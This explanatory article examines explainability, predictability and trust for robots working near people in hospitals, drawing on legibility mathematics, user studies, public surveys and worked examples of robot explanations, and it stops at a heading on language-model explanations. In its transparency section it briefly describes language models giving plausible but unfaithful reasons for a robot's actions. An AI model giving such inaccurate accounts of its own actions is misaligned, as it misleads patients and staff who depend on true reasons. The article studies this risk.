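# Explainability, predictability and trust when robots work close to people, especially in healthcare

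## What do explainability, predictability and trust mean for a robot within arm's reach?

Explainability, predictability and trust are central ideas in human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. Explainability is a robot's ability to give reasons for its actions that people can understand. Predictability is how closely its behaviour matches what someone who knows its goal would expect. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the robot because they expect it to act as it should. These ideas matter wherever robots share space with people, including factories and homes. They matter more in hospitals because the people nearest the robot are often ill, in pain or unable to move away.

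In August 2026 the Danish company ROPCA announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared Arthur, a fully autonomous robot that scans muscles and joints with ultrasound (Imaging Technology News, *Danish Firm Receives FDA Clearance for Ultrasound Robot, AI Software*, 2026). A scan by such a robot might go like this. A woman with swollen knuckles lays her hand on a table while a nurse watches from across the room. A robot arm lowers a probe onto the first joint, presses, slides along the finger and lifts. Above the third knuckle it stops for a few seconds, then goes back to the second.

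The patient would like to know what the arm is doing, why it went back and where it will go next. The robot may be retaking a blurred image, or its camera may have lost track of her hand, and she can't tell which from the chair. The nurse has to decide whether to stop the robot, and her decision depends partly on how much she trusts it and whether that trust is justified.

### Transparency and its parts

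The patient's questions all concern transparency, which is how well people can understand what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Legibility covers what the robot is doing, and means how quickly and confidently an observer can infer its goal from its movement. Explainability covers the robot's reasons, and predictability covers its next action.

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility from predictability by what the observer already knows. A movement is legible if she can work out the goal from it, and predictable if she already knows the goal and the movement is what she expects. Suppose a patient knows that the third knuckle comes next, but sees the probe retreat. The movement is unpredictable, but it is still legible if she can tell at once from the probe's path that it is heading for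 the second knuckle.

Not everyone uses the words this way. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) lists several rival definitions of transparency. One treats it as the opposite of unpredictability, another as the user's understanding of the robot's ability, intent and situational constraints, and another as the robot offering explanations. The what-why-next version is a fairly recent attempt to combine them. Angelopoulos and colleagues began with a fourth component, "meta-understanding", meaning how far the other three help a person form a mental model of the robot, but it did not emerge as a separate factor in the answers they used to build TOROS, their transparency questionnaire. They also suspect that lay people may not separate legibility from predictability, since anyone who understands what a robot is doing may feel that they could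 have predicted it. Because definitions differ, two experimenters can each report that transparency raised trust when one added a spoken explanation and the other changed the path of a robot's arm.

An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the action, not just a plausible one. Mazzola and colleagues warn that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce convincing explanations that don't reflect the robot's internal reasoning. For example, if the arm went back because its camera lost the hand, "I am taking a second picture to be thorough" would be clear and polite, but unfaithful because it gives the wrong reason.

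Disclosure of limits is a separate issue, and means telling people what the robot cannot do, lacks information about or may get wrong. If the robot performs poorly on badly deformed joints and nobody mentions it, the patient might follow every movement of the probe without knowing about that weakness.

### Trust and reliance

The definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable comes from organisational psychology, where Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed it in 1995 for relations between people at work. Being vulnerable means having something at stake, as the woman with her hand under the probe does. Someone watching the scan through a window may think highly of the robot but is not vulnerable to it.

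She expects the robot to perform well, finding the joint and pressing no harder than it must. She also expects honesty and good intent, and here her confidence rests largely on the people behind the machine, who decide what its voice tells her, what its camera records and whether to disclose its failures. She may be sure that the arm is accurate and still suspect that the company is hiding something. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that Angelopoulos and colleagues gave their participants, has separate items for performance and for honesty and good intent. They distinguish both from transparency, which concerns whether people can understand the system. Someone who understands a robot well may still not trust it enough to let it touch her.

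Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do, such as following the robot, accepting its result or overriding it. The two often don't match. A nurse with six other patients may let a scan continue although she doubts it, and a patient may tick "I trust this robot" and then flinch every time the arm comes down. Researchers who collect only ratings therefore measure trust but not reliance, which is a serious gap in a hospital, where the harm comes from what people do.

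Neither more trust nor less is good in itself. Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is more trust than its performance warrants and undertrust is less. Take Focalist, a handheld robot from the company Mendaera that helps clinicians carry out procedures through the skin under ultrasound guidance. According to Imaging Technology News' *Clinical Data Validates Handheld Robotic System Across Urology, Anesthesiology and Nephrology* (2026), the company announced technical success in 60 of 61 procedures, with no adverse events due to the device. Now imagine some clinicians who use it to place needles:

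- One accepts its guidance for the kind of patient in the study and keeps checking the needle on the image. Her trust is calibrated.
- Another stops looking at the image because the last few dozen needles went in without trouble. He overtrusts the device.
- A colleague puts it away after a single miss and goes back to working freehand, although she misses more often that way. She undertrusts it.

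The example also shows how hard it is for clinicians to match their trust to a robot's performance when nobody has measured that performance well. One failure in 61 procedures is a rate of 1.6%, but with so few procedures, a true rate of almost 9% would still be within the usual 95% margin of error. The figure is also weak evidence about patients unlike those in the study.

### What physical closeness adds

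A robot that makes a mistake may push against somebody's hand before anyone can check what it is doing. When a program gives badly wrong advice on a screen, a doctor can still reread it, ask a colleague and ignore it.

Contact is often unavoidable. An ultrasound probe has to press on the skin to produce an image, so engineers can limit the force but not eliminate it, and pressure that goes unnoticed on a healthy forearm may hurt on an inflamed knuckle. A robot arm moving at a modest 25 centimetres a second crosses half a metre in two seconds. In that time the person has to notice the movement, make sense of it and get out of the way, so they cannot also read a paragraph of explanation. Some patients could not act on a warning even if it came in time. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), for example, gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and a person in its later stages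 may be unable to pull an arm back.

How much people need to understand depends on how they share the space. Ait Ameur, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | Arrangement | Healthcare example |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Separate workspaces | A robot dispenses medicines in a secured area of a Saudi pharmacy while pharmacists counsel patients |
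| Synchronisation | Same space at different times | A robot disinfects an empty, sealed room with ultraviolet light for 20–25 minutes |
| Cooperation | Same space and time, separate tasks | Courier robots carry goods for hospital kitchen staff |
| Collaboration | Same task, together | A robot helps nurses to move patients, cutting the maximum force they exert by 51% |

In the pharmacy and the sealed room, walls and timetables keep people safe, so it hardly matters whether anyone can tell what the robot is about to do. When people and a robot share a space at the same time, safety depends partly on people understanding what the robot will do.

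A robot that shares a floor with people also affects some who never agreed to take part. The woman in the scanning chair has presumably consented to her scan, but the man in the next bed has not consented to anything, nor has a visitor who meets the robot coming around a corner. They have not been briefed and may not know whether it can stop for them.

A robot's body also affects what people expect of it. Mazzola and colleagues note that people very easily attribute thoughts, intentions and emotions to robots, which can lead them to overestimate what the machine can do. Fluent language can cause the same mistake with chatbots, but a robot also has physical cues. People may assume that a robot with eyes can see, or that one with hands could catch a falling patient. Designers can use such cues to make a robot easier to understand, so simply removing them is not the answer.

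### Healthcare robots in 2026

The term "healthcare robot" covers machines with little in common, and who is at risk depends on the machine. Delivery robots mostly meet staff and passers-by. Researchers who observed the kitchen delivery robots in Ait Ameur and colleagues' 2026 review found that people working beside the robots had to adapt to routines that kept changing.

In surgery the patient is usually asleep, so the staff are the ones who need to follow the robot's movements. Surgeons at Mount Sinai performed New York City's first robotic nipple-sparing mastectomy in November 2026 (AZoRobotics, *Mount Sinai Performs New York City’s First Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy*, 2026). Most surgical robots do little by themselves. The surgeon typically steers the instruments from a console, with assistants and nurses beside the arms. The console can now be much further away. Kelly (2026), in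 *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, describes companies preparing for operations in which the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient. The team at the table would then be the only people who could physically reach the patient if something went wrong.

Imaging and needle robots work on patients who are often awake. Arthur performs the scan itself, whereas a clinician holds Focalist. Blood-drawing machines are more like Arthur. The Dutch company Vitestro has built one that finds a vein and inserts the needle by itself, and was testing it on hospital patients in the Netherlands by 2024. The patient sits beside the device with their arm within its reach, and a member of staff supervises.

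People wear some rehabilitation robots on their bodies. Mass General Brigham's *Robot assists individuals with upper limb disabilities* (2025) describes an inflatable robot worn on the shoulder. In nine people with ALS or stroke, it predicted the wearer's intended movement with 94% accuracy. That is a good result for a small study, but the wearer may feel the remaining errors as a push on the arm. Companion robots seldom push anyone, but people are often alone when they use them. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging began giving older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot meant to ease loneliness. Its owners mostly use it at home, without a nurse or researcher to correct a wrong idea of what it understands.

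Humanoids are the newest kind of robot on hospital wards. Since April 2026 the Maugeri hospital in Milan has been testing Alter-Ego, a robot 1.2 metres tall with expressive eyebrows, in a department that treats people with ALS. The University of Pisa, which developed it with the Italian Institute of Technology, calls it the first humanoid designed to support clinical staff in caring for these patients. It can bring a bottle of water, guide someone to treatment or stand in for a doctor who is working remotely. The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 31-year-old patient in a wheelchair entering his pain level on a screen on the robot's chest, which sends the data straight to the nurses. La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale* reports that by November the pilot also covered a second site, Montescano, and suggests that the robot might pass small weights to a physiotherapist.

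In June, however, a human operator was controlling Alter-Ego remotely, and the robot was due to run autonomously from July, according to InternetUA's *В італійській лікарні тестують 1,2-метрового робота для допомоги пацієнтам* (2026). A patient who met the robot in June and attributed the operator's judgement to it would have had a poor basis for predicting how the autonomous version would behave, even though it looked the same. Researchers sometimes create this situation deliberately in Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The Milan team is clear about one limit, with the neurologist Raquel Piras stressing that nobody has considered letting the robot give patients their pills.

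### Does the public want robots in care?

People's views of AI in health and care depend a good deal on which use they are asked about. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents from autumn 2024, 55% saw robotic care assistants as beneficial, compared with 86% for software that assesses cancer risk from a scan and 36% for mental health chatbots. Only 24% had heard of robotic care assistants before, so most respondents were judging them from a description.

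People sound far less keen on robots for care when asked to choose between a robot and a person. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports a late-2025 poll of 9,000 adults in nine countries. For looking after the sick, the elderly or children, 71% preferred a human and 12% a robot. For lifting and transporting heavy things, 68% preferred the robot. About 45% were comfortable with robots helping in hospitals and clinics, compared with 63% for factories and warehouses. Hexagon commissioned the survey and sells automation technology to industry, so its conclusion that robots should win acceptance in industry first deserves some caution, but the gap between care and lifting is too wide to be explained by Hexagon's commercial interest.

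These results are compatible, because a person can think care robots useful and still want a human at the bedside. Asking people to choose between the two leaves out the most likely arrangement, a nurse working with a robot. Studies also differ in what they mean by "robot". *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, a 2024 comparison of Japan, Ireland and Finland, used a definition broad enough to include systems that monitor older people and their surroundings, which are very different from a machine that lifts someone out of bed. University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* reports that most of nearly 5,000 people in an international study were cautiously open to robots in home care, and that trust, safety and privacy were central to acceptance. The sample included robot developers,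 who are not typical of the general public.

American surveys show a similar split between approving of a technology and wanting it for oneself. In December 2022, 59% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they would not want AI-driven robots performing parts of their own surgery, even though a majority considered such robots an advance for medicine, according to IT-Online. That figure is now old, and Pew's 2026 work covers AI in healthcare generally, so it bears on robots only indirectly. Pasquini (2026) reports in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 47% of 3,488 adults expected AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them. Respondents were open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but generally wanted a human to review its work.

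Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of adults think it is extremely or very important that providers tell them when AI is used in their care, according to Healthcare Dive. Nearly half were unsure whether anyone had already used it in their care, and 53% felt they had little or no say in the matter. A robot arm is harder to overlook than a program that reads X-rays, but the patient still cannot see whether software or a distant operator is moving it.

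## How do people work out what a robot is about to do?

A patient who has asked for water expects the robot's arm to go straight to the cup. Her visitor, who missed the request, sees the arm move across the bed and has to work out where it is going. A predictable movement will often satisfy both, but when two possible goals are close together, it may not be legible, because the visitor may not be able to tell which one the robot is heading for.

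### The mathematics of a clear reach

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) puts this conflict into mathematical form. It uses the principle of rational action from psychology, which holds that observers expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. C measures a path's inefficiency and could simply be its length. The predictability of a path to a known goal is exp(−C), so the most efficient path scores highest, and each increase of 1 in C cuts the score to about 37% of what it was.

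For legibility, the observer has seen only part of the movement and considers each possible goal G in turn:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G − cheapest cost from start to G])

P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved. The expression in square brackets is the detour the robot would have made if G were its goal. A longer detour makes G less likely. The planner scores a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal along it, giving more weight to early moments because a correct guess is of little use once the hand has arrived.

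Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the left of two equally likely objects, at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). An observer can weight each object by exp(−detour), where the detour is the extra distance the hand would travel compared with going straight to that object from the start. Halfway along the straight path to the left object, the hand is at (−0.5, 2) and has travelled 2.06 units. The detour for the left object is zero. Reaching the right object would take another 2.5 units, which makes a detour of 0.438. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for the left object and exp(−0.438) = 0.645 for the right, so the probability of the left object is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61, only a little better than chance.

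Now let the hand bow outwards through (−1.5, 2). The detour for the left object grows to 0.438, but the detour for the right object grows to 1.578. The weights become 0.645 and 0.206, which gives the left object a probability of 0.76. In exchange the path is 0.44 units longer, and its predictability score falls by a factor of 0.645. A still wider bow gains little and costs a lot:

| Path to the left object | Length | Probability of the left object at that point | Predictability relative to the straight path |
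|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (−0.5, 2) | 4.12 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Bowed, through (−1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.645 |
| Bowed widely, through (−3, 2) | 6.43 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

No bow could raise the probability above 0.88 in this example, because the objects are 2 units apart and the hand's distances to them can't differ by more than that. The figures also depend on the scale of the cost. Halving the unit of length would double every cost and change 0.61 to 0.71, so anyone who wants the figures to describe real observers has to fit the scale to those observers' guesses.

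*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested the model on 432 people online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. On a score that combined speed and correctness, people who saw the legible path averaged 6.75 and those who saw the predictable path averaged 5.73. Random guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the paths was real but small, as the type of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores between people.

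The path designed to be predictable, a direct reach, matched what viewers expected from the dot and the human, but not from the robot, HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on the cost function that observers assume the robot follows, and people unfamiliar with the robot don't all assume the same one.

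Too much exaggeration can also confuse people, which the formula doesn't account for. In another experiment with 320 people, Dragan and Srinivasa let the path stray increasingly far from the efficient one. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. They then showed 90 people the first half of selected paths. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal and more likely to believe that the robot was going for neither object. The model can't produce that answer because its list of goals doesn't include "neither". Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path can be, so that the robot doesn't exaggerate beyond what people can follow.

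### Working beside a moving arm

Someone watching a video has nothing else to do, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people worked with a real two-armed robot to prepare orders in a mock tea shop. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups and the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour, so anyone who recognised the cup early could start early. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which reaches the goal without collisions but may wander on the way. The researchers chose the functional paths that revealed the least about which cup the robot was reaching for, so the comparison shows functional motion at its worst.

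When the cups stood close together, legible motion cut the time people took to identify the right one by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. The total time for the order did not differ significantly. Some participants guessed early but then lost part of the gain by looking back at the robot to check. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage, and it did not significantly raise ratings of trust or safety at either spacing. The benefits were modest, and the task was designed to reward early guessing.

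Functional motion did worse on nearly every measure. Some people leaned away from the arm. Others made up reasons for its wandering, saying the robot seemed to be searching or had "tricked" them, although the planner had just connected randomly sampled positions.

The participants also rated the legible reach as at least as predictable as the direct one. Yet when the researchers showed both to 16 people online who didn't have to identify a cup, about 70% chose the direct reach as the one they expected. People who find a movement easy to work with seem to decide afterwards that they expected it. A nurse who calls a robot predictable at the end of a shift may therefore mean only that it was easy to work with.

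Handovers are harder because the two hands have to meet. Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, studied them in virtual reality, where participants used a hand-held tool to take a peg from a simulated robot arm. In one experiment with 24 people, they set off sooner and took a straighter path when the robot started moving on its own than when it waited for them. A waiting robot gives the person no movement to use as a cue.

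A second group of 24 tried different approach speeds and moments for turning the peg to its final angle. When the robot turned the peg only in the last half of its 1.2-second approach, people took longer to reach it and missed it more often than when the robot had turned it before setting off. Movements that slowed down smoothly at the end helped people bring the tool closer to the peg before the final pick-up. These results suggest that a robot handing over a cup should turn the handle towards the patient early and slow down smoothly as it arrives.

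The experiments were exploratory, and participants could not feel the peg. Keenan and Dessing also excluded five people in the second group from the analysis because they had missed more than half their pick-ups. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of normal coordination, but hospitals have to plan for the people who struggle most with a handover.

### Gaze, lights, sound and projected paths

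A robot with a head can show where it is about to act by looking there. In *Meet me where i'm gazing*, Moon, Troniak and colleagues (2014) had a humanoid robot hand water bottles to 102 people under three gaze conditions. People reached earlier when the robot looked at where the handover would happen. In *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*, Zheng, Moon and colleagues (2014) went through video of 97 people frame by frame. They confirmed that the robot's gaze changed when people reached, and found that it also changed where people looked.

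According to a digest by the eye-tracking company Pupil Labs, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch put eyes or arrows on the screen of an industrial robot arm in 2026 and found that either cue helped people anticipate the arm's movements, but only when the cue was reliable. They repeated the study with new participants to check the result, which few teams in this field do.

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues compared several signals on the four-legged robot Spot. They showed 210 people short videos and asked them to choose what the robot would do next from six answers.

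| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken phrase | about 82% |
| Written phrase | about 88% |

People who saw no signal chose the right answer 14% of the time, no better than guessing among six options, yet they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. Adding a second matching signal to a clear one made people more confident but no more accurate. Trust hardly varied between signals, and none of the differences was statistically significant, so a robot can become far easier to anticipate without people trusting it more.

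The test favoured words because a display reading "TURNING LEFT" almost states the answer "Turn Left", and the researchers enlarged the display in the videos but hadn't optimised the body movements. They warn that online clips may overstate how well such signals work in person, where there is noise and not everyone reads the language or stands in the right place. Words are still the obvious choice when a gesture can't express what a robot is about to do. In care, the most important example is warning a patient before touching them.

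Robots can also project their intended path onto the floor or show it in a headset. Cohen and colleagues mention both methods when discussing earlier work but tested neither. Unlike a flashing lamp, a projected line can show exactly which strip of floor the robot will use. But a patient lying in bed can't see the floor, and the line becomes misleading if the robot changes its plan without redrawing it.

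Designers also have to decide which of a robot's intentions to show. A nurse who meets a delivery robot in a corridor probably doesn't care whether it is going to the pharmacy or the kitchen, but she needs to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots whose motion reveals their destination with ones whose motion reveals the passing side. The benefit of legible motion depended on which of the two the robot showed and whether the person was distracted. Distraction is normal on a ward, so a signal that works only on attentive people in a laboratory may help little there.

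### Measuring predictability from what people expect

In October 2026 Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, proposed a way around the problem that HERB exposed. They drop the assumption that observer and robot share a cost function, and ask people to demonstrate the motion they would choose or endorse for a given goal. From the demonstrations they would fit a probability distribution, p_H, over possible movements. They then define:

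- **Predictability:** (1/N) × log p_H(whole movement | true goal, context), where N is the number of time steps. It is high when the robot moves as people's demonstrations suggest it should.
- **Legibility:** the average over time of p_H(true goal | movement so far, context), with more weight on early moments. This has the same form as the 2013 score, with measured expectations in place of an assumed cost.

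Demonstrations can take a lot of work to collect, and a human arm can't imitate every robot. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose also using the moments when people step in to correct the robot. They multiply the probability of each movement by the estimated chance that nobody would intervene, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a robot might be able to bring a cup across the patient's chest or around the foot of the bed, with 30% of demonstrations going across the chest. If people interrupt half of the deliveries across the chest but only a tenth of the others, the weights become 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. After rescaling, the route across the chest has a probability of 19%.

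One example is a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly patient. The hospital would collect demonstrations that reflect what patients and bystanders expect, score the robot against them, and check the scores with people who had not contributed demonstrations. When the robot was unsure how the patient would move, its controller would prioritize predictable motion over speed.

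Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend testing whether the robot still moves as people expect under occlusion and delay, for instance when something blocks its camera's view of the patient's hand or its images arrive late. They propose other trials with ambiguous goals and with conditions unlike those in the fitting data. Rare events need separate reporting, since one unexplained lunge may matter more than many normal trials but would barely change an average. They report no results from these proposed tests.

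Learning from people's demonstrations is better than guessing at a cost function, but people can expect different motions. Five people imagined five different reaches for the robot HERB. A distribution fitted to all five would give each reach a moderate score, even though each would surprise most of the group. Patients who can't move their arms also couldn't demonstrate the motions they expect, so bystanders would have to do it for them.

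Pagliarani and colleagues also argue that the robot's motion should convey most of what it is about to do, with lights or speech reserved for whatever stays ambiguous. Words did far better than body movement in Cohen and colleagues' videos, which seems to be evidence against this. But those movements were not optimised, and a planned reach differs from a robot dog leaning to one side. The mock tea shop is better evidence for relying on motion, though only for tasks in which people are watching the arm.

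### Can people learn a robot's habits?

A robot's operators could teach people its policy (the rules that determine what it does in each situation) instead of changing how it moves. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a study released in August 2026, tried two methods that work in school mathematics. In self-explanation, learners write down the reasons for their answers. With erroneous examples, they see a wrong answer, explain the mistake and correct it.

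The "robots" were figures on an on-screen grid. One picked up a package and delivered it, with a penalty for every step and a larger one for crossing mud. Narayan showed the mud as coloured squares so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The other robot could reduce its total penalty by fetching a skateboard first. After watching demonstrations, 39 participants practised predicting the route in new grids. The control group only drew the route, a second group also explained it, and a third started from a wrong route based on common errors in earlier research. Everyone took a test straight away, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

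The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly in their scores on either test, how much they forgot, how much they felt their understanding had improved or how taxing they found the learning. The groups that wrote explanations did slightly better on the later test than on the first, and the control group did slightly worse, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The later test had between 8 and 12 people per group, and Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 and perhaps 40.

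The robot's policy clearly affected how well participants did. Their routes were much closer to the best ones for the delivery robot than for the skateboard robot, whose trade-offs were more finely balanced. A hospital might therefore gain more from giving a robot simple rules than from improving how it teaches people complicated ones. Among participants who wrote explanations, those who reasoned about what the robot gained or lost by each route tended to do better than those who copied the demonstrations. But the groups were tiny, and able learners may prefer to reason that way.

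### Learned controllers and unexpected stops

Simple rules for predicting a robot's movements are easiest to provide when the robot follows a script. A scripted delivery robot takes the same line down the corridor every morning, and a porter can learn its route in a week. A growing number of robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Because the model computes each movement from the current camera images, a crumpled blanket or a change in the light may alter the robot's path, and people in the room have no way of knowing why. If the training data contained several ways of doing a task, the robot may pass to the left of a cup one day and to the right the next. Nobody can find the rule by inspecting the network either, so there may be no simple rule to teach people.

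Learned controllers can also change after people have got used to them. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a policy may improve while the user still expects the behaviour shown in the first training session. The robot is then less predictable to that user, even though it performs better.

Learning is only part of the explanation, though. The arm that seemed to trick people in the tea shop ran on a conventional planner with no neural network. Developers can also train a network to favour predictable movements, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend for the cup handover.

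Stopping is usually the safe choice when a collision is coming, but an unexplained halt is as surprising as a swerve because people expect a moving arm to keep moving. The robot might be giving way, planning a new route or breaking down, and each calls for a different response. Someone who thinks it is giving way may reach into its path just as it starts again. If the robot is helping a patient to stand, stopping halfway can be more dangerous than finishing.

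In the worked example, the path's predictability score would stay the same if the hand froze halfway, because a pause adds no length. A score based on speed would change, because the hand would have to move faster afterwards to arrive on time. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), in which 15 people shared control of a robot arm, paused the movement in simulation to ask people questions. It left the pauses out with the real arm because stopping partway would have disrupted the interaction and put participants at greater risk.

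People are much less surprised when a robot slows down at a point where they expect it to, such as the end of a handover. A well-placed delay can even serve as a signal. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers*, people sorted blocks into boxes, and the robot HERB held on to a block until it had finished looking towards one of the boxes. The delay drew people's attention back to HERB's head, and they followed its gaze more often. They did so even when the suggestion seemed odd, so a delay can also get people to follow bad advice.

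Robots that stop too often create another problem, because staff who see ten needless stops in a morning are likely to ignore the eleventh, even if it matters. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot which only ever avoids contact may halt or withdraw so often that working with it becomes impossible. They recommend that a robot's fallback behaviour be simple and recognisable, and that a robot openly give way or ask when it can't resolve an ambiguity through motion. The probe that halted above the third knuckle, for example, could lift to the same resting height at every pause and show a light used only to mean "checking the image".

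## How does a robot explain its actions, and is the explanation true?

If the ultrasound arm shows a light that means "checking the image", the patient knows what the arm is doing but has to ask why the image needed checking. Language models have made understandable answers easy to produce, but it is much harder to make sure they are faithful.

### What people want to ask

People want to ask robots about much more than the reasons for their actions, although researchers in explainable robotics have concentrated on "why" questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions these people would want to ask the robots. About 21% were about details of the task, such as the temperature the robot had cooked the food at. Another 13% were about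 what the robot could do, and 11% were about how well it had done. "Why" questions made up just under 10%.

The participants also rated how important each answer was to them, and gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure it was acting correctly, although these made up only 6% of the total. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. This low rating may not apply on a hospital ward, because the videos came from public robot demonstrations, where little goes wrong. Someone watching a robot fold a shirt has less need of a reason than a patient who has just seen the probe turn back. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, and most patients are novices too.

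Evidence from an industrial task supports this. Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026) describes a study by Verena Szojak in which people assembled a bicycle with a robot arm, thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews. They needed to know the arm's current state at all times, and preferred guidance that suited the moment over complex or generic explanations. Short texts and lights worked well for them. Interviews are better at showing what people like than what helps them, but nurses with their hands full would probably prefer the same kind of guidance.

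A robot's appearance also affects the kind of explanation people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), 180 UK residents wrote the explanations they would expect from a household robot for ten everyday actions. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots: a wheeled machine with a gripper, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. In most of the 1,800 explanations, people attributed mental capacities to the robot, mainly perceiving, wanting and thinking. They gave more of these explanations when the robot looked more human.

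Kopecka and Such counted references to perception generously, including statements like "The fridge was empty" because the robot must have perceived the fridge. This inflates the overall share of such references but doesn't explain the difference between the robots, since the same rules applied to all three. However, they used only one robot at each level, so something else about Nadine may have contributed to the difference.

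Such everyday language doesn't have to make an explanation false. "I lost sight of your hand" is a fair translation of a camera-tracking failure.

### Reading the robot's rules

A robot's explanation can come from its rules, a comparison with another action it might have taken, a language model's summary of the robot's logs, or text that the robot's controller generates before each movement.

A robot's explanation can come most directly from the rules that control it. Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the robot keeps checking as it works. Suppose a rule in the ultrasound arm's tree makes it lift the probe and return to the last joint with a clear image if the camera's confidence score for locating the hand stays below 0.5 for a second. The robot then records which condition failed and uses it to fill in a prepared sentence, "I went back because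 my camera lost sight of your hand." The explanation is faithful because the failed check did cause the arm to go back.

It is also shallow, because the rule can't explain why the camera lost the hand (perhaps because of glare or a sleeve) or why the engineer chose 0.5. The robot must also record the condition when it acts. If it works out a reason afterwards from the latest camera image, the hand may be back in view, and the explanation would then be wrong.

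### Why this route and not that one?

In the household dataset, 28% of "why" questions named an alternative, such as why the robot had picked an orange and not some other fruit. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that people expect a comparison even when they don't name an alternative. In those cases, the robot could look for likely alternatives itself, such as the other fruit on the table.

If a robot plans by comparing costs, it can answer by working out what the alternative would have cost. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre a second. It can reach a nurse by a clear 70-metre route, or by a 40-metre corridor where it expects to wait two minutes while porters move beds. The time for each route is the distance divided by the speed, plus the wait:

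- **Long route:** 70 ÷ 1 + 0 = 70 seconds
- **Short route:** 40 ÷ 1 + 120 = 160 seconds

The robot goes the long way because it expects to save 90 seconds. The two routes would take equally long if the wait were 30 seconds, so with any shorter wait it should use the corridor. How much of this it should say depends on who is asking:

| Listener | What the robot should say | What the listener can do with it |
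|---|---|---|
| Nurse waiting for the delivery | "I'll be there in about 70 seconds. I expect the shorter way to take 90 seconds longer." | Decide whether to wait or fetch the item herself |
| Patient in the corridor | "I'm going the other way because I'd have to wait here." | Stop worrying about where the robot will pass |
| Engineer | "Chose A: 70 m, no wait, 70 s. Rejected B: 40 m, expected wait 120 s, total 160 s. B is faster if the wait is under 30 s." | Check the estimate and the arithmetic |

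All three answers come from the same calculation, so what the robot tells a nurse won't contradict what it tells an engineer. The patient gets the least detail but still gets the actual reason.

An expected wait is an average, so it doesn't show how much the wait varies. If the corridor is clear half the time and means a four-minute wait the other half, the average is still two minutes, but the short route takes either 40 seconds or 280. The robot would have arrived sooner by the corridor on half of its trips. A nurse who walks past and finds the corridor empty may think the robot made a mistake, so it would be better to tell her that the wait there is unpredictable.

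A comparison can also be accurate without being the reason for the robot's choice. Suppose the hospital bars robots from the short corridor at night. The robot would take the long route even if the corridor were empty, yet a program that compared travel times afterwards could report that the long route was 90 seconds faster. To be faithful, the comparison has to cover everything the planner took into account, including rules that exclude an option. This is harder with a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, because it may have no list of rejected options to compare.

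### Explanations written by language models

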